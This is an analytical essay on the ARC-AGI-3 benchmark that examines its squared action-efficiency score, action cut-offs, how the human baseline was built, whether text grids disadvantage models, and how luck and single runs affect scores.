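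Finally, squaring magnifies errors in the baseline. If the human players on a level used unusually few actions and the baseline is 20% too low, every AI that uses more actions than that baseline loses 36% of its credit on the level, instead of the 20% it would lose without squaring.

### The cut-off at five times the human median

The technical report limits a model to five times the human median number of actions on each level, because testing a model on the full set costs tens of thousands of dollars. If the median is 20 actions, the Foundation stops the run after 100.

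The report admits that this may lower scores slightly but calls the difference "negligible", because squaring leaves so little credit at that point anyway. For the level itself this is right. An agent that takes five times as many actions as the baseline gets (1/5)² = 4%, so the cut-off can cost at most 4% of that level's credit. (It also means that the Foundation's standard example, an AI that takes 100 actions against a baseline of 10 and gets 1%, couldn't happen in an official test. The run would end at 50 actions with nothing.)

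But players have to complete the levels in order, so an agent that the Foundation stops on level 2 never reaches level 3. Suppose an agent in the five-level game would need 101 actions to finish level 2, one more than the limit, but would play the other four levels at human speed. It would score 87.2% without the cut-off and 6.7% with it. Level 2 itself accounts for only half a point of that difference.

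So "negligible" is true only if an agent that is very slow on one level would also have done badly on the later ones. That was probably a safe assumption in March 2026, when the best models were scoring under 1%, but it is less safe for stronger models, which can be lost for a long time and then play well once they've worked out the rules. The Foundation hasn't said how many runs it stopped this way or on which levels, so it's unclear how much the rule matters in practice.

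A single limit for the whole game would avoid the problem. In the example, the limit would be 750 actions, and the confused agent needs only 231. The longest possible run would be no longer than it is now, but the average run would probably be longer, since a hopeless agent could use every allowed action on one level.

*OPINE-World* used a similar limit in one experiment, stopping a run once the current level could no longer earn 5%, at about 4.5 times the baseline. This is a sensible way to save money when comparing three versions of the same system, but it's more questionable in an official score.

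### Better than human, and nobody said to hurry

The squared score is capped at 115%, which an AI reaches by using slightly fewer actions than the baseline. If the baseline is 100 actions, an AI that finishes in 40 gets the same score as one that finishes in 93. In the *Schema* experiments, Fable 5 used 57% of the human action total over all 183 public levels and scored 99.2%. A system that matched the baseline on every level would have scored slightly higher, at 100%. *VISTA* therefore reports total actions next to RHAE to distinguish runs with the same score.

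Removing the caps isn't an attractive solution either. Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Witness*, built a benchmark of puzzles in which the player draws a path across a grid without knowing which paths are allowed. They scored 18 models with the RHAE formula, then again without the caps, and then against the shortest possible solution in place of the human reference. These are the results for the first five levels of each game:

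| Model | RHAE | Without caps | Against the shortest solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.4 | 156.3 | 20.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.6 | 210.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 29.8 | 224.1 | 19.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.6 | 182.7 | 17.6 |

Each column has a different winner. Without the cap, GPT-6 Astra Pro scores more than twice the human reference despite solving only 23% of all levels, because a few very fast solutions outweigh many failures. The Foundation was worried about this effect. The cap seems a reasonable tradeoff in a test of whether machines have reached human level, but RHAE is close to useless for ranking machines that have passed that level.

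Another objection is that the model isn't told what the score measures. The official prompt in the technical report instructs it to win but doesn't mention the number of moves. A model that takes this literally could sensibly try every button ten times before doing anything else, and its caution would lower a score meant to measure intelligence.

The Foundation answers that people and models got the same information, so neither side had an advantage. But the same instructions may affect them differently, because people get bored, while a model may not be deterred by another thousand moves. Running the test again with one sentence added to the prompt would show how much this matters, but unfortunately the Foundation hasn't published such a comparison.

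### Do action counts still separate people from machines?

The designers chose this measure for more than convenience. In August 2025 ARC Prize wrote that action efficiency revealed a clear divide between human and AI performance. Before the launch, it hypothesized that the divide would last and that even an AI that solved a game might need far more exploration than a person.

That prediction proved wrong within six months of the launch. ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in its Provider Adapter harness, which lets a model use the memory features its provider built. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels. On average, it used 51.7% fewer actions per level.

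Its score in that test was 98.6%, which does not show its margin over the baseline. Without the cap, a level finished in 51.7% fewer actions than the baseline would score 429%.

This comparison supports only limited conclusions because its baseline is a typical successful player, not an expert, and it covers only levels that Astra completed, although with a score of 98.6% Astra can't have missed many. ARC Prize also hasn't published the same comparison for the Standard harness, its more basic test condition, where Astra's best score was 62.7%. Some of the missing 37 points must come from levels Astra never finished and some may come from wasted moves, but we can't tell from the score alone how many points were lost to each.

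Still, Astra is not the only system to need far fewer moves than people. Fable 5 did too in the *Schema* experiments, though with much more help from its harness. It wrote a program that worked as a private copy of the game, where it could try thousands of moves without any of them counting.

ARC Prize now describes a "binary-like pattern" in which brute-force programs still waste huge numbers of moves, but a frontier model generally plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands how a game works. Ning and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they told Opus 5 the hidden rules of their validation puzzles, its score rose from 59.9 to 97.8 and it solved all five levels in each of 40 runs, so its trouble had been in finding the rules. The same help raised the score of Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, only from 8.0 to 10.1. The pattern therefore seems limited to the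 strongest language models.

Even for those it's only approximate. With Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary coding harness, Fable 5 finished 14 of the public games but got full marks in only seven. In the other seven, it understood enough to complete every level but took too many moves on at least one.

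## The human baseline and what 100% means

GPT-6 Astra's score of 98.6% compares it with people, so the score's meaning depends on which people. ARC Prize claims both that humans can solve 100% of the games and that a system scoring 100% has matched the human baseline. But OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48%, so an ordinary person who played the games would probably score well below 100%.

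### Who took part

More than 1,200 people had played the preview games online by August 2025. ARC Prize did not use their results for scoring because it couldn't tell whether a player's first recorded game was really their first. Instead, it brought members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions, where each person had one attempt at each game. They were paid a fixed fee plus $5 for every game they finished. ARC Prize put the fixed fee at about $130 in April 2026 and at $115 in September.

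According to the technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Six days before the report's date, ARC Prize had given the number of participants as 458, and in September it wrote "approximately 500", which is presumably rounded. It hasn't explained the difference between 458 and 486. The report mentions excluding sessions in which people made little effort, so 458 may be the number left after those exclusions.

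The number of players per game matters more, and it is small, so every baseline depends on a handful of people. The report gives the number as exactly ten, but in the published data most public games have 10 to 15 plays, and lp85 has 54 because it was one of the early preview games. Rejected candidates must often have had fewer than ten, since 2,893 attempts over 414 candidates averages about seven each.

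ARC Prize did not select participants for skill at puzzles and didn't tell them the study was related to AI. The X account scaling01, one of the benchmark's best-known critics, objected that people who sign up to solve puzzles aren't "regular people". Chollet replied that many of the testers were unemployed or under-employed and that other benchmarks use people with PhDs. People who are free for a paid session on a weekday are not a random sample, but there's no obvious reason to think they are unusually good at these games.

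### "Humans can solve 100%"

The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people finished each one, which was the requirement for including a game in the benchmark. Nobody had the chance to finish them all, because participants tried only about nine games in a session.

The 100% figure also follows from how ARC Prize selected the games. It revised or left out any game that fewer than two people finished, so the remaining games would have been 100% solvable however hard people had found the candidates. ARC Prize kept 135 of the 414 candidates, though it probably rejected some of the rest for different reasons, such as being too similar to another game.

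The 42% solve rate on the public games is a little low because lp85, with 15 solves in 54 plays, counts heavily. Weighting every game equally gives an average of 45%. ARC Prize says that five or more people typically finished a game, which is true of 16 of the 25 public games. But in 15 of the 25, fewer than half of the people who tried succeeded.

Some very hard games can also pass the two-finisher rule by luck. If only one person in ten can finish a game, the chance that at least two of ten testers will finish it is 26%. If one person in five can finish it, the chance is 62%. A game that fails can also be revised and tested again, which gives it another opportunity to pass. Some of the games are therefore probably harder for people than the test results suggest.

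On the other hand, the solve rate probably understates what people could do if they kept trying. *VISTA* reports that the study limited people to 20 minutes per game, loosely enforced, with a hard stop at 30. The median failed attempt lasted only 5.9 minutes, compared with 8.1 for a successful one, so most of the people who failed must have given up or reached the end of their session. Giving up was sensible, since abandoning a difficult game cost at most $5 and left more time to earn $5 on an easier one.

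A solve rate of around half is not unusual for people who are new to a game. For PlayerBench, the benchmark presented in *Game2Player* (2026), 15 people played a range of games with at most ten minutes per attempt and succeeded on 51.8% of first attempts. The paper lists that number beside the models' scores in the results table and describes it as a reference for first-time play, not an upper bound. On the ARC-AGI-3 scale, people appear at 100%, and readers have to check the replay data to see how often they failed.

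### From the second-best player to the median

To set the baseline for a level, ARC Prize ranks everyone who finished it by number of actions, fewest first. At launch, it used the second-best player's count. Since 14 April 2026, it has used the *upper median* to reduce the effect of luck. This is the middle player's count or, when two players share the middle, the higher of their counts. Under ARC Prize's scoring rules, the baseline is therefore the third-best count when four or five players finish.

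Suppose an AI takes 60 actions on a level. This is how it would score against different groups of finishers:

| Actions taken by the finishers | Old baseline | New baseline | AI's old score | AI's new score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20, 30 | 30 | 30 | 25% | 25% |
| 20, 30, 40, 60 | 30 | 40 | 25% | 44% |
| 20, 30, 40, 60, 90 | 30 | 40 | 25% | 44% |

The new rule is quite generous with four finishers, because an ordinary median would be 35. It changes nothing with two finishers, since the second-best player is also the slower of the two, or with three, since the second-best player is the median. Judging by the published replays, the levels where it changes nothing include the last and most heavily weighted level of five public games (bp35, g50t, ka59, sp80 and su15).

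ARC Prize recorded the new rule in its change log on the day of the change. The technical report, dated six days after that, defines the baseline as the upper median, but a later passage still gives the second-best player as the baseline. That passage must be left over from the earlier version.

Five testers finished the game re86. Under the new rule, four of them score 100% and the fifth scores 89%, according to ARC Prize. Four out of five can match a median because each level has its own baseline, testers who dropped out later still count on the levels they completed, and extra credit from fast levels can make up for slow ones.

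### The players who drop out

The median covers only people who finished the level, which is nearly everyone on the first level of a game but may be very few on the last. Of the 12 people who played sp80, at least ten finished level 1, seven finished level 2, five finished levels 3 and 4, three finished level 5 and two finished level 6. If ARC Prize used these replays, the standard for level 6 comes from the two most successful players, and that level counts six times as much as level 1.

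This can make a large difference. Suppose that, besides the five finishers in the last row of the table, five more people tried the game but gave up before finishing the level. If they had carried on and each had needed more than 90 actions, the upper median of all ten would have been above 90. The AI that took 60 actions would then have easily beaten the baseline and received the maximum score for the level, instead of the 44% it gets against the five actual finishers. Some people who gave up may have been bored rather than slow, so the true effect is probably smaller.

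A rough comparison suggests that even people who finish the games take more actions, on average, than the official baselines. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) reports 144 successful runs by 64 paid participants, who were recruited online and asked to think aloud as they played the public games. These runs took 136,876 actions in total, or about 950 each. The official baselines come to roughly 680 actions per game, judging by the totals that *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) reports for one AI system.

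So these players typically used about 40% more actions than the baseline, although all of them succeeded. Part of the difference comes from comparing an average with medians, because a few people who wander for a long time raise an average a lot. Some games also appear more often than others in the dataset, and talking while playing may have affected how people played. The study kept only the successful runs, so it can't be used to get a better estimate of the solve rate.

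ARC Prize's study paid participants $5 for each game they finished, however many actions they used, and gave them limited time. They therefore had good reason to try things quickly instead of stopping to think. The same people might have set a stricter baseline if they had been offered a bonus for using fewer actions.

### Did ARC Prize exaggerate the gap?

At launch, the headline comparison was that humans solve 100% of the games and the best AI systems score below 1%. The Decoder pointed out that these numbers are not on the same scale. The human figure is the share of games that at least two people finished, while the AI figure is one system's average score, with penalties for wasted actions.

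scaling01 tried to work out what a person would get on the AI scale. The account assumed that the median person finishes 60% of the games and takes 1.5 times as many actions as the second-best player. That gives 0.6 × (1 ÷ 1.5)², or about 27%. momom2, writing after the baseline had changed, read the human average off ARC Prize's graphs and put it somewhere between 40% and 80%. The commenter called the headline comparison "basically p-hacking", a term for trying different analyses until one gives the result a researcher wants.

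OpenAI's later estimate of 48% came from the official gameplay logs for the public games. A machine that picked a random tester for each game and copied that person's moves would score about 48%.

This affects how we should read mid-range scores. With OpenAI's memory settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games. That is 80% of the average tester's score, although it could be mistaken for just over a third of human level. OpenAI had an obvious interest in making this comparison, but the logs are public and anyone can check it. There is no equivalent figure for the hidden games, where the human average could be lower if the games really are harder for people too, as the technical report states.

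The accusation that the scoring created the gap is much weaker. Even with a human score of 48% instead of 100%, people are far above the launch models. The penalties also can't have hidden many finished games. The best launch score in the April report is 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6 on 55 semi-private games. Because of the cut-off at five times the human median, a model gets at least 4% for each level it finishes, and so at least 4% for each finished game. Seven finished games would have given Opus 4.6 at least 0.51% overall, so it finished at most six games (11%), and probably far fewer. People finished 42% on the public set.

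ARC Prize's estimate that the April changes raised scores by only half a point doesn't show much for the AI systems, because their scores were so close to zero that no reasonable change of baseline would have moved them by many points. Doubling the baseline would have raised a score from 0.25% to at most 1%.

The half-point change in human scores is more informative, since those scores are in the middle of the scale, where a new baseline should have a visible effect. If the figure is right, the second-best and median players usually took similar numbers of actions, and the old rule was less harsh than it sounded. But half a point seems surprisingly small, because the total baseline for the 15 public games revised that day rose by 11%, enough to turn a level score of 40% into nearly 50%. ARC Prize doesn't give its calculation, so it's hard to reconcile these figures.

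The published launch scores leave this unclear. In March, The Decoder listed Opus 4.6 at 0.25%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.37% and GPT-5.4 at 0.26%. The April report gives them as 0.50%, 0.40% and 0.20%. The new rules can only raise a score, so GPT-5.4's drop must have another cause, perhaps a repeated run or a change in the hidden games.

The objection to using the second-best player as the baseline no longer applies, except on levels with only two or three finishers. scaling01 also complained that an AI playing at human level would score below 100%. Under the old rule, that was true of any system that played like a typical successful tester. Such a system no longer falls short, but one that plays like the average tester, including those who fail, still does. The complaint about the headline also stands, because in September ARC Prize still wrote that humans "can solve 100% of the environments"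 without mentioning there how often they don't.

There is no good evidence that ARC Prize chose its rules to make AI look bad. Removing games that people can't finish is a reasonable way to build a test of what people can do, and the Foundation released the replays that let others calculate the lower human average. "Humans solve 42% of the public games on their first attempt, and AI almost none" would have been a fairer headline, and still a striking one in March 2026.

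### Average, best and expert players

ARC Prize's definition of AGI refers to what a human can learn and how efficiently, but it doesn't specify which human. The two-finisher rule fits the part about what a human can learn, since it tests whether anyone can do the task. For efficiency, ARC Prize chose the typical person among those who succeeded as the baseline, but other baselines are possible.

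One possible baseline is the average person, including those who fail. AI GameStore, another game benchmark, sets 100 to the median score of everyone who played a game, as *VISTA* describes. This is the right comparison for someone who wants to know whether a machine would do better than a typical person. On ARC-AGI-3 it would be a low bar, because the median player doesn't finish most of the public games. The baseline would also depend heavily on how long people were willing to keep trying, and therefore on how much they were paid.

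Lehmann and colleagues rank AI runs against the 340 usable human replays, game by game. A rank shows how many of the people who tried the game did worse, including those who gave up. But most games have only 10 to 15 human players, and if a system beats all of them, its rank can't show by how much.

Scoring against the best human performance would be stricter but less stable than scoring against the median. The technical report tracks a "best first-run playthrough", which combines the fewest actions anyone took on each level, even if a different person set each record. This number tends to fall as more people play, whereas a median doesn't drift in this way. The record for lp85 is the best of up to 54 attempts, while the record for r11l is the best of ten, so lp85 would have a tougher baseline just because more people tried it.

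An expert could be either the best first-time player or someone who has practised the particular game. A practised player can come close to the shortest possible solution, and the report tracks that performance too. The difference between the two is roughly the number of actions it takes to learn the game. Nobody could be expected to match a practised player on a first attempt, so practised play would be a poor pass mark for a test of learning. But it remains a useful comparison once systems have passed the ordinary baseline. When every version of the *Tycho* harness averaged at least 98.68% on the public games with the newest models, Lehmann and colleagues switched to comparing action counts with the best known route.

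The other kind of expert has played hundreds of puzzle games but never these. Such experts would be a good comparison for a model that may have trained on many similar games, and a claim that AI learns new games better than any human would need that comparison to support it. ARC Prize's study didn't include such a group.

ARC Prize writes that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than "the median tested human" on nearly all levels. This understates Astra's result, especially on late levels, because the median covers only testers who finished the level, and most of the weaker players had dropped out before the late ones. The same selection made low AI scores look worse. ARC Prize could also compare Astra with the best testers, since it knows the fewest actions anyone took on each hidden level, but it has published only the comparison with the median.

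## Whether people and models take the same test

The human baseline is a fair standard for AI only if people and models face the same task. ARC Prize says they do: "Humans and AI received identical information." Under its testing policy, it aims to use exactly the same procedure for every test-taker.

As far as the rules go, this is true, since neither side is told them and both learn which controls are available. ARC Prize says that both also get the same "system prompt", though it can't have been the same word for word, because the models' prompt explains how to format a reply. Most of the other conditions differ:

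| | People | Models in the official test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| View | A coloured picture | 64 rows of 64 numbers, as text |
| Animations | Play on the screen | At most seven frames per action |
| Controls | Keys, buttons and mouse | The name of a control, or coordinates |
| Memory | Their own | Whatever the harness preserves |
| Tools | No code interpreter or scratch pad | None by default |
| Motivation | A fee, plus $5 per finished game | An instruction to win |
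| Limits | About 20 minutes per game | Five times the human median actions per level, and 12 hours |

The limits on frames and hours come from the description of the official harness in *VISTA*.

### Equal information and equal access

The text grid contains everything in the picture, and a model can read a cell's exact position from it, while a person has to judge the position by eye. But the same information can be much harder to use as text. Two cells that touch vertically in the picture are 64 numbers apart in the text. A person looking at the picture sees a wall at a glance, while a reader of the text has to work out that the numbers line up. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) prints one of the older ARC puzzles both ways, and the version in digits is far harder for a person to solve.

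The games don't require text. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) points out that the benchmark lets the harness send images, grids, summaries of the objects or lists of changes. ARC Prize probably chose text partly because it also tests models that cannot process images.

People and models each have an advantage in memory. Without any help, people remember much of what they noticed, while a model can lose old turns when its context window fills. But the official prompt tells the model that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn, so it can write itself notes, which the human testers couldn't do.

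The incentives also differ. People could gain by leaving a hard game for an easier one, and ARC Prize excluded the sessions of those who did so after making little effort. It describes no such exclusion for a model that plays carelessly. Some testers restarted levels after finding the solution to improve their efficiency, so they evidently cared about it even though the bonus didn't depend on it. The prompt in *VISTA* does ask the model to use as few actions as possible, but *VISTA* changes too much else to isolate the effect of that instruction.

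### The case that perception decides the score

The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* says the games are turn-based because the main challenge should be "reasoning, rather than perception". But players still have to find the objects in the grid.

In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines results on ARC-AGI-3. Banwait, an independent researcher, built an agent called Sarbloh for the prize competition. Before the model chooses a move, ordinary code finds the objects in the frame, draws a map and writes a short briefing. The briefing first lists "measured" facts, for example that the player can reach a certain object in six steps. It then lists guesses, for example that a yellow bar shows the moves left, and gives an easy way to check each one.

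In Banwait's most striking experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro played the first level of ls20 with the same prompt but different views of the game:

| What the model had | Actions |
| --- | --- |
| Text grid | 200–300, without finishing |
| Picture | 12–24 |
| Picture and a description of its parts | 12 |
| The same, plus the ability to run code | 6 |

The human baseline is about 10. As Banwait acknowledges, this result comes from a single trial on the tutorial level of one public game. It would be close to decisive if it held across many games.

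A second experiment used a harder level of the same game. The model saw pictures throughout, and in one condition it also got an "oracle briefing" that explained what each object was for and how the mechanics worked. The model used up all its actions without the briefing but finished in six actions when it had one. Banwait concludes that the model could plan all along and had failed only because it misperceived the game. The first claim is reasonable, but the second doesn't follow, because the briefing also gave away the rules, and finding the rules is a large part of what the games test. Ning and colleagues got a similar improvement by telling Opus 5 the rules of their puzzles, without improving its perception.

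Banwait also compared nine ways of presenting the opening frames of two games, using a 28-point answer key. The key, written in advance, included points for identifying the player's piece, the goal and a winning plan. A text-only version scored 3. The full briefing with its map scored 25 and used about a tenth as much text.

The scores in between weaken the case that this result is about perception. A cleaned-up picture alone scored 8, while a version with guesses about each object's role scored 20. Those guesses rely on conventions of game design and did badly on the other 23 public games, identifying the player's piece in only 6 of 14 keyboard games. The grading also wasn't blind, and it seems to have rewarded what each presentation stated rather than how well a model played after reading it.

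The evidence from actual play is weaker still. Sarbloh finished 143 of the 183 public levels and scored 59.4% with the briefing and map switched off, and finished 138 and scored 63.5% with them on. Each setup was run only once, and the two runs differed in other ways too, so Banwait calls the comparison "suggestive only". Sarbloh's best score on the hidden competition games rose from 10.98% to 16.53% in the version that added the full perception engine, but that version also changed how the agent managed its memory.

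Banwait attributes 72% of the points lost in the first of those public runs to "perceptual misinduction", but that figure is just the share lost on levels the agent never finished. The term covers any wrong belief about what an object "is or does", so it includes mistakes about the rules. In vc33, for example, the agent declared the game unsolvable after 739 actions and then made 1,240 more, which is hard to attribute to a problem with seeing.

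### The case that the text format is not the obstacle

ARC Prize counters that models can succeed through the same text interface. On a variant of the game tr87, Opus 4.6 scored zero by itself and 97.1% with a purpose-built harness. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that neither perception nor the format was limiting the models.

This rules out the idea that the text lacks information the model needs. It doesn't show that the model could interpret the grid without help, because the harness let it run code on earlier frames, and that code may have analyzed the grid for it. Opus 4.6 also scored zero on bp35 with and without the harness, so perception could still have been the obstacle in that game.

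*VISTA* has the best direct comparison. When *VISTA* replaced the text grids in the official setup with pictures, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 47.32%. The two scores come from different ways of accessing the model, so the change of format may not explain the whole increase.

Pictures may help by leaving the model much more room to think, as well as by making the games easier to see. A turn with seven frames takes about 28,000 tokens as text and about 2,200 as pictures. *VISTA* suggests this explanation. In its complete harness, which gives the model notes and access to every earlier frame, text and pictures scored about the same, though text used slightly more actions and more than twice as many tokens. So GPT-5.6 Sol can understand these games from text if it has enough help with memory.

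*VISTA* also tested the same games drawn in 3D, which changes how they look but not how they work. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 99.00% to 84.12%, and its action count more than doubled. This is probably the clearest evidence that difficulty in seeing can still lower a strong model's score, though ARC Prize doesn't use 3D pictures.

Weaker models may struggle with either format. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and the older LLaVA-1.5 on static puzzles presented as pictures. Success rates rose by 11 to 13 percentage points when the model described each picture in words before solving the puzzle. On one set of puzzles, LLaVA-1.5 solved 34.5% from its own descriptions and 82.5% from GPT-4o's. That is strong evidence of a perception problem, but here the models had trouble with the pictures, and text helped. Wang and colleagues also attributed about 80% of failures to perception, which probably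 overstates how many failures perception alone caused. They classified each failure by its first error, and a model that misread the picture might have failed at the reasoning anyway.

Giving a model pictures doesn't guarantee success in the games either. The second-place entry for the competition's first milestone prize gave labelled images to Gemma-4-31B, a fairly small model, and Banwait lists its score as 0.87%.

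GPT-6 Astra scored 98.6% in the Provider Adapter harness. That harness changes how the model's memory works, so the model presumably still received text. If so, the text format is no longer a serious barrier for the strongest models, though it could still have held back the models that scored below 1% in March.

Banwait is right that the way a harness presents a game can change the score enormously. But the claim that perception governs the results is much too strong, because the experiments that support it usually also change what the model knows about the rules or the memory available to it.

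### What the models got wrong in 160 replays

A model makes a perceptual error if it is wrong about what is on the screen, and a reasoning error if it describes the screen correctly but draws the wrong conclusion. It is sometimes possible to tell which error a model made from a record of its reasoning, but not from its score.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays from two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had AI coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and then checked the findings by hand.

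The most common problem was that a model identified what a control did but not how it fitted into the game. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by step 4 that one control rotated a container, and by step 6 it had observed another control pour paint. It never worked out that it should turn the container and then dip it to reproduce a target pattern in the corner.

Winning a level didn't always help with the next one. In ka59, Opus 4.7 correctly read the layout of two characters and two targets, and finished the first level in 37 actions. It wrongly treated clicking as a way to teleport the active character, but the level was easy enough to win anyway. The next level required matching shapes and pushing them. Opus 4.7 kept clicking the targets to "fill" them and never recovered.

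These look like errors of reasoning. In ar25, Opus 4.7 recognised by step 4 that objects moved as mirror images, although it was reading rows of numbers. Banwait says the text format destroys this kind of spatial relationship.

Other errors are harder to classify because they involve both seeing and reasoning. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about matching a symbol, as if it were Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. The models also saw Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong in games that worked quite differently. In these cases, they based a whole theory of the game on a superficial resemblance.

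The two models also failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on a wrong theory and act on it. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, including correct ones, but had trouble committing to any of them. In ar25 it identified the mirror effect but then went back to considering whether the game was Tetris or Tower of Hanoi, a failure that better vision probably wouldn't have prevented.

The replays can't show how much of the overall failure came from reasoning. ARC Prize gives no count for each type of error, and an object that a model overlooks won't appear in its reasoning. Perhaps Opus 4.7 missed that the pattern in the corner of cd82 was a target. GPT-5.5's reasoning also came from a separate "analysis mode", because the model didn't return it in the standard test.

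### What should a fair test equalise?

People bring a lifetime of visual experience to the games, and many have also played video games. The designers excluded letters, numerals and familiar symbols, but ls20 still has three lives and a bar that shrinks as the player moves, which anyone who has played video games will probably recognise. Models know about many games from their training, though the replays suggest that this knowledge can mislead them as well as help.

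Whether these head starts are unfair depends on what the score is meant to measure. A machine that can't make sense of the screen should get a low score on a test of whether it can learn any skill a person can, because that is a real shortcoming. But if the test is meant to show whether the machine reasons worse than a person, its trouble perceiving the screen distorts the result.

One option is to give people and models the same input. Making people play from rows of numbers would tell us little about how well they learn. Sending pictures to the models makes more sense, though it would exclude text-only models and favour companies that have worked hard on image processing.

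Equalising *abilities* means compensating for a model's poor vision, and it's hard to decide how much help to give. Telling a model that two cells touch is fairly harmless, but identifying the goal for it solves part of the game. Even Banwait's "measured" facts can do this, since the number of steps to an object is only useful if the code has correctly identified which piece the player controls.

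The best option is probably to equalise opportunities by giving each test-taker the game in a form it can use well, with no hints added. People already get the game in such a form. ARC Prize could offer every model both a text version and a picture version, then publish the two scores side by side to show how much the format affects each model's score. Human eyesight might still give people an advantage, but it would be odd to remove that advantage from a test that defines general intelligence by what humans can learn.

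## Limiting the role of chance

Luck can affect the scores even if people and models get the games in equally usable forms. A player who presses buttons at random may stumble on a solution, and a careful player may guess wrong when nothing on the screen shows which choice is better. An official score also comes from one run through 55 games, so a second run, or another 55 games, might give a different number.

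### Winning by random play

In the preview competition of summer 2025, programs that searched more or less at random took the top two places. ARC Prize tested eight agents on three hidden games. The winner, StochasticGoose, built by Tufa Labs, used about 14,000 actions for each level it finished. Blind Squirrel, which came second, kept a map of the screens it had seen and avoided moves that went in circles or changed nothing. It scored 6.71%, lower than the language-model entry, Fluxonian, but finished 13 levels to Fluxonian's five. ARC Prize conceded that some of the preview games were "too friendly to random search".

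The Foundation now tests each game with random players before accepting it. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, describes one test of up to 50,000 moves and another of a million, in which random play must not beat any level after the tutorial.

The Foundation's software also maps the ways a level can unfold. It tries each valid move from the opening position, records the state that follows, and repeats this from each new state. When two routes lead to the same state, it merges them. The software can then calculate the exact chance that a random player wins, or put bounds on that chance if the level is too big to map completely. On the first level of ls20, the chance is 1 in 355. The Foundation's limit for accepting a level is 1 in 10,000.

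By that standard, the first level of ls20 is 28 times too easy to win by luck. The limit presumably applies only from the second level on, since the report accepts occasional lucky wins on tutorials. On later levels, the limit should make such wins very rare. If the semi-private games have as many levels on average as the public ones, they have about 400 in total. A random player with one attempt at each would win at most 0.04 levels on average if every level met the limit.

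But StochasticGoose did not play completely at random, because it learned which clicks had an effect. Suppose only 8 of the 4,096 cells respond, and a player wins by clicking five of them in the right order. Clicking the wrong one of the eight sends the player back to the start, and clicking any other cell does nothing. A player who clicks anywhere on the grid needs about 19 million clicks on average, so random play would probably not beat the level in the million-move trial. A program that has learned which eight cells respond, and clicks only those, needs about 37,000.

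The scoring guards against this kind of search better than the trials do. If a person needs 20 actions to complete that level, a solution that takes 37,000 would score almost nothing, and an official test would end after 100 actions.

A model can still do well on a tutorial level by luck, which is one reason these levels have a low weight. In a six-level game, a perfect first level and nothing else adds 0.09 percentage points to the total score on the semi-private set. That is negligible for a model scoring 60%, but the launch models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, so luck on a few tutorial levels could have changed their ranking.

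Tufa Labs has since moved away from random search. Its entry The Duck, one of the winners of the 2026 competition's first milestone prize, uses a language model that writes code, according to ARC Prize. The new rules probably encouraged this, but language models had also become much better at the games by then.

### Unlucky guesses

The games are deterministic, so the same moves always have the same results. Players can still be unlucky because they don't know the rules or the whole layout when they start. ARC Prize found at least one level where an early choice could make it impossible to finish in the fewest possible actions. It regards incomplete information as a natural part of many games. The problem was that the original baseline, the second-best human, was so demanding that one bad guess could dominate a player's score.

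Suppose a level begins with four identical tunnels and no way back. One tunnel leads to the exit in 20 actions and the others take 30. An AI that picks a long tunnel and makes no other mistake gets 100% if the baseline is 30, but only 44% if it is 20. The baseline depends on how many of the human testers happened to pick the short tunnel:

| People who finished the level | Chance of a baseline of 20, second-best player | Chance of a baseline of 20, upper median |
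| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 37% | 10% |
| 10 | 76% | 2% |

Testing more people reduces the effect of lucky guesses on the median, whereas under the old rule it raised the chance that at least two of them had guessed right.

A model can also be unlucky in its first ideas about a game. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* tested several versions of an agent on the public games, with one run per game in each condition. One version scored 4.76% on r11l, a game that all ten human testers finished, when it used the stronger of two models at the higher of two reasoning settings. That score is the credit for completing the first of six levels. The same version scored 47.62%, 85.93% and 100% with the other three combinations of model and setting. The study attributes the low score to temporary "tunnel vision", not to a general inability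 to solve the game.

In another run, the agent took 1,008 actions to finish the first level of sk48, where the human baseline is 61. An official test would have cut it off after 305 actions, and it would have scored zero for the whole game.

### How far off a single run can be

ARC Prize uses a single run in its official tests and doesn't publish error bars, but we can estimate roughly how large they should be.

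Suppose a model averages 60% on the 55 semi-private games, and its scores on individual games have a standard deviation of 35 points, which is a measure of how widely they spread around the average. The *standard error* estimates how much the average would typically change with a different 55 games of the same kind:

> 35 ÷ √55 ≈ 4.7 points

A 95% confidence interval is about twice that in each direction, so roughly 51% to 69%.

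The 35 is only an illustration, because ARC Prize doesn't publish scores for individual hidden games, but it seems plausible. In Zeng and colleagues' per-game results for the public set, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 86.1% in their Schema harness, with a standard deviation of about 21 points. A model in the middle of the scale would normally have a wider spread, since it finishes some games and gets almost nothing on others. Close to 100%, scores have little room to vary, so the standard error becomes small.

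Comparing two models is a little easier because they play the same games. If each model's score has a standard error of 4.7 points and their scores are uncorrelated, the standard error of the difference is 6.7 points. If the models tend to struggle with the same games, some of the chance variation cancels out, and a correlation of 0.5 between their scores reduces the standard error of the difference to 4.7 points. Even then, a lead of three or four points is very weak evidence that one model is better.

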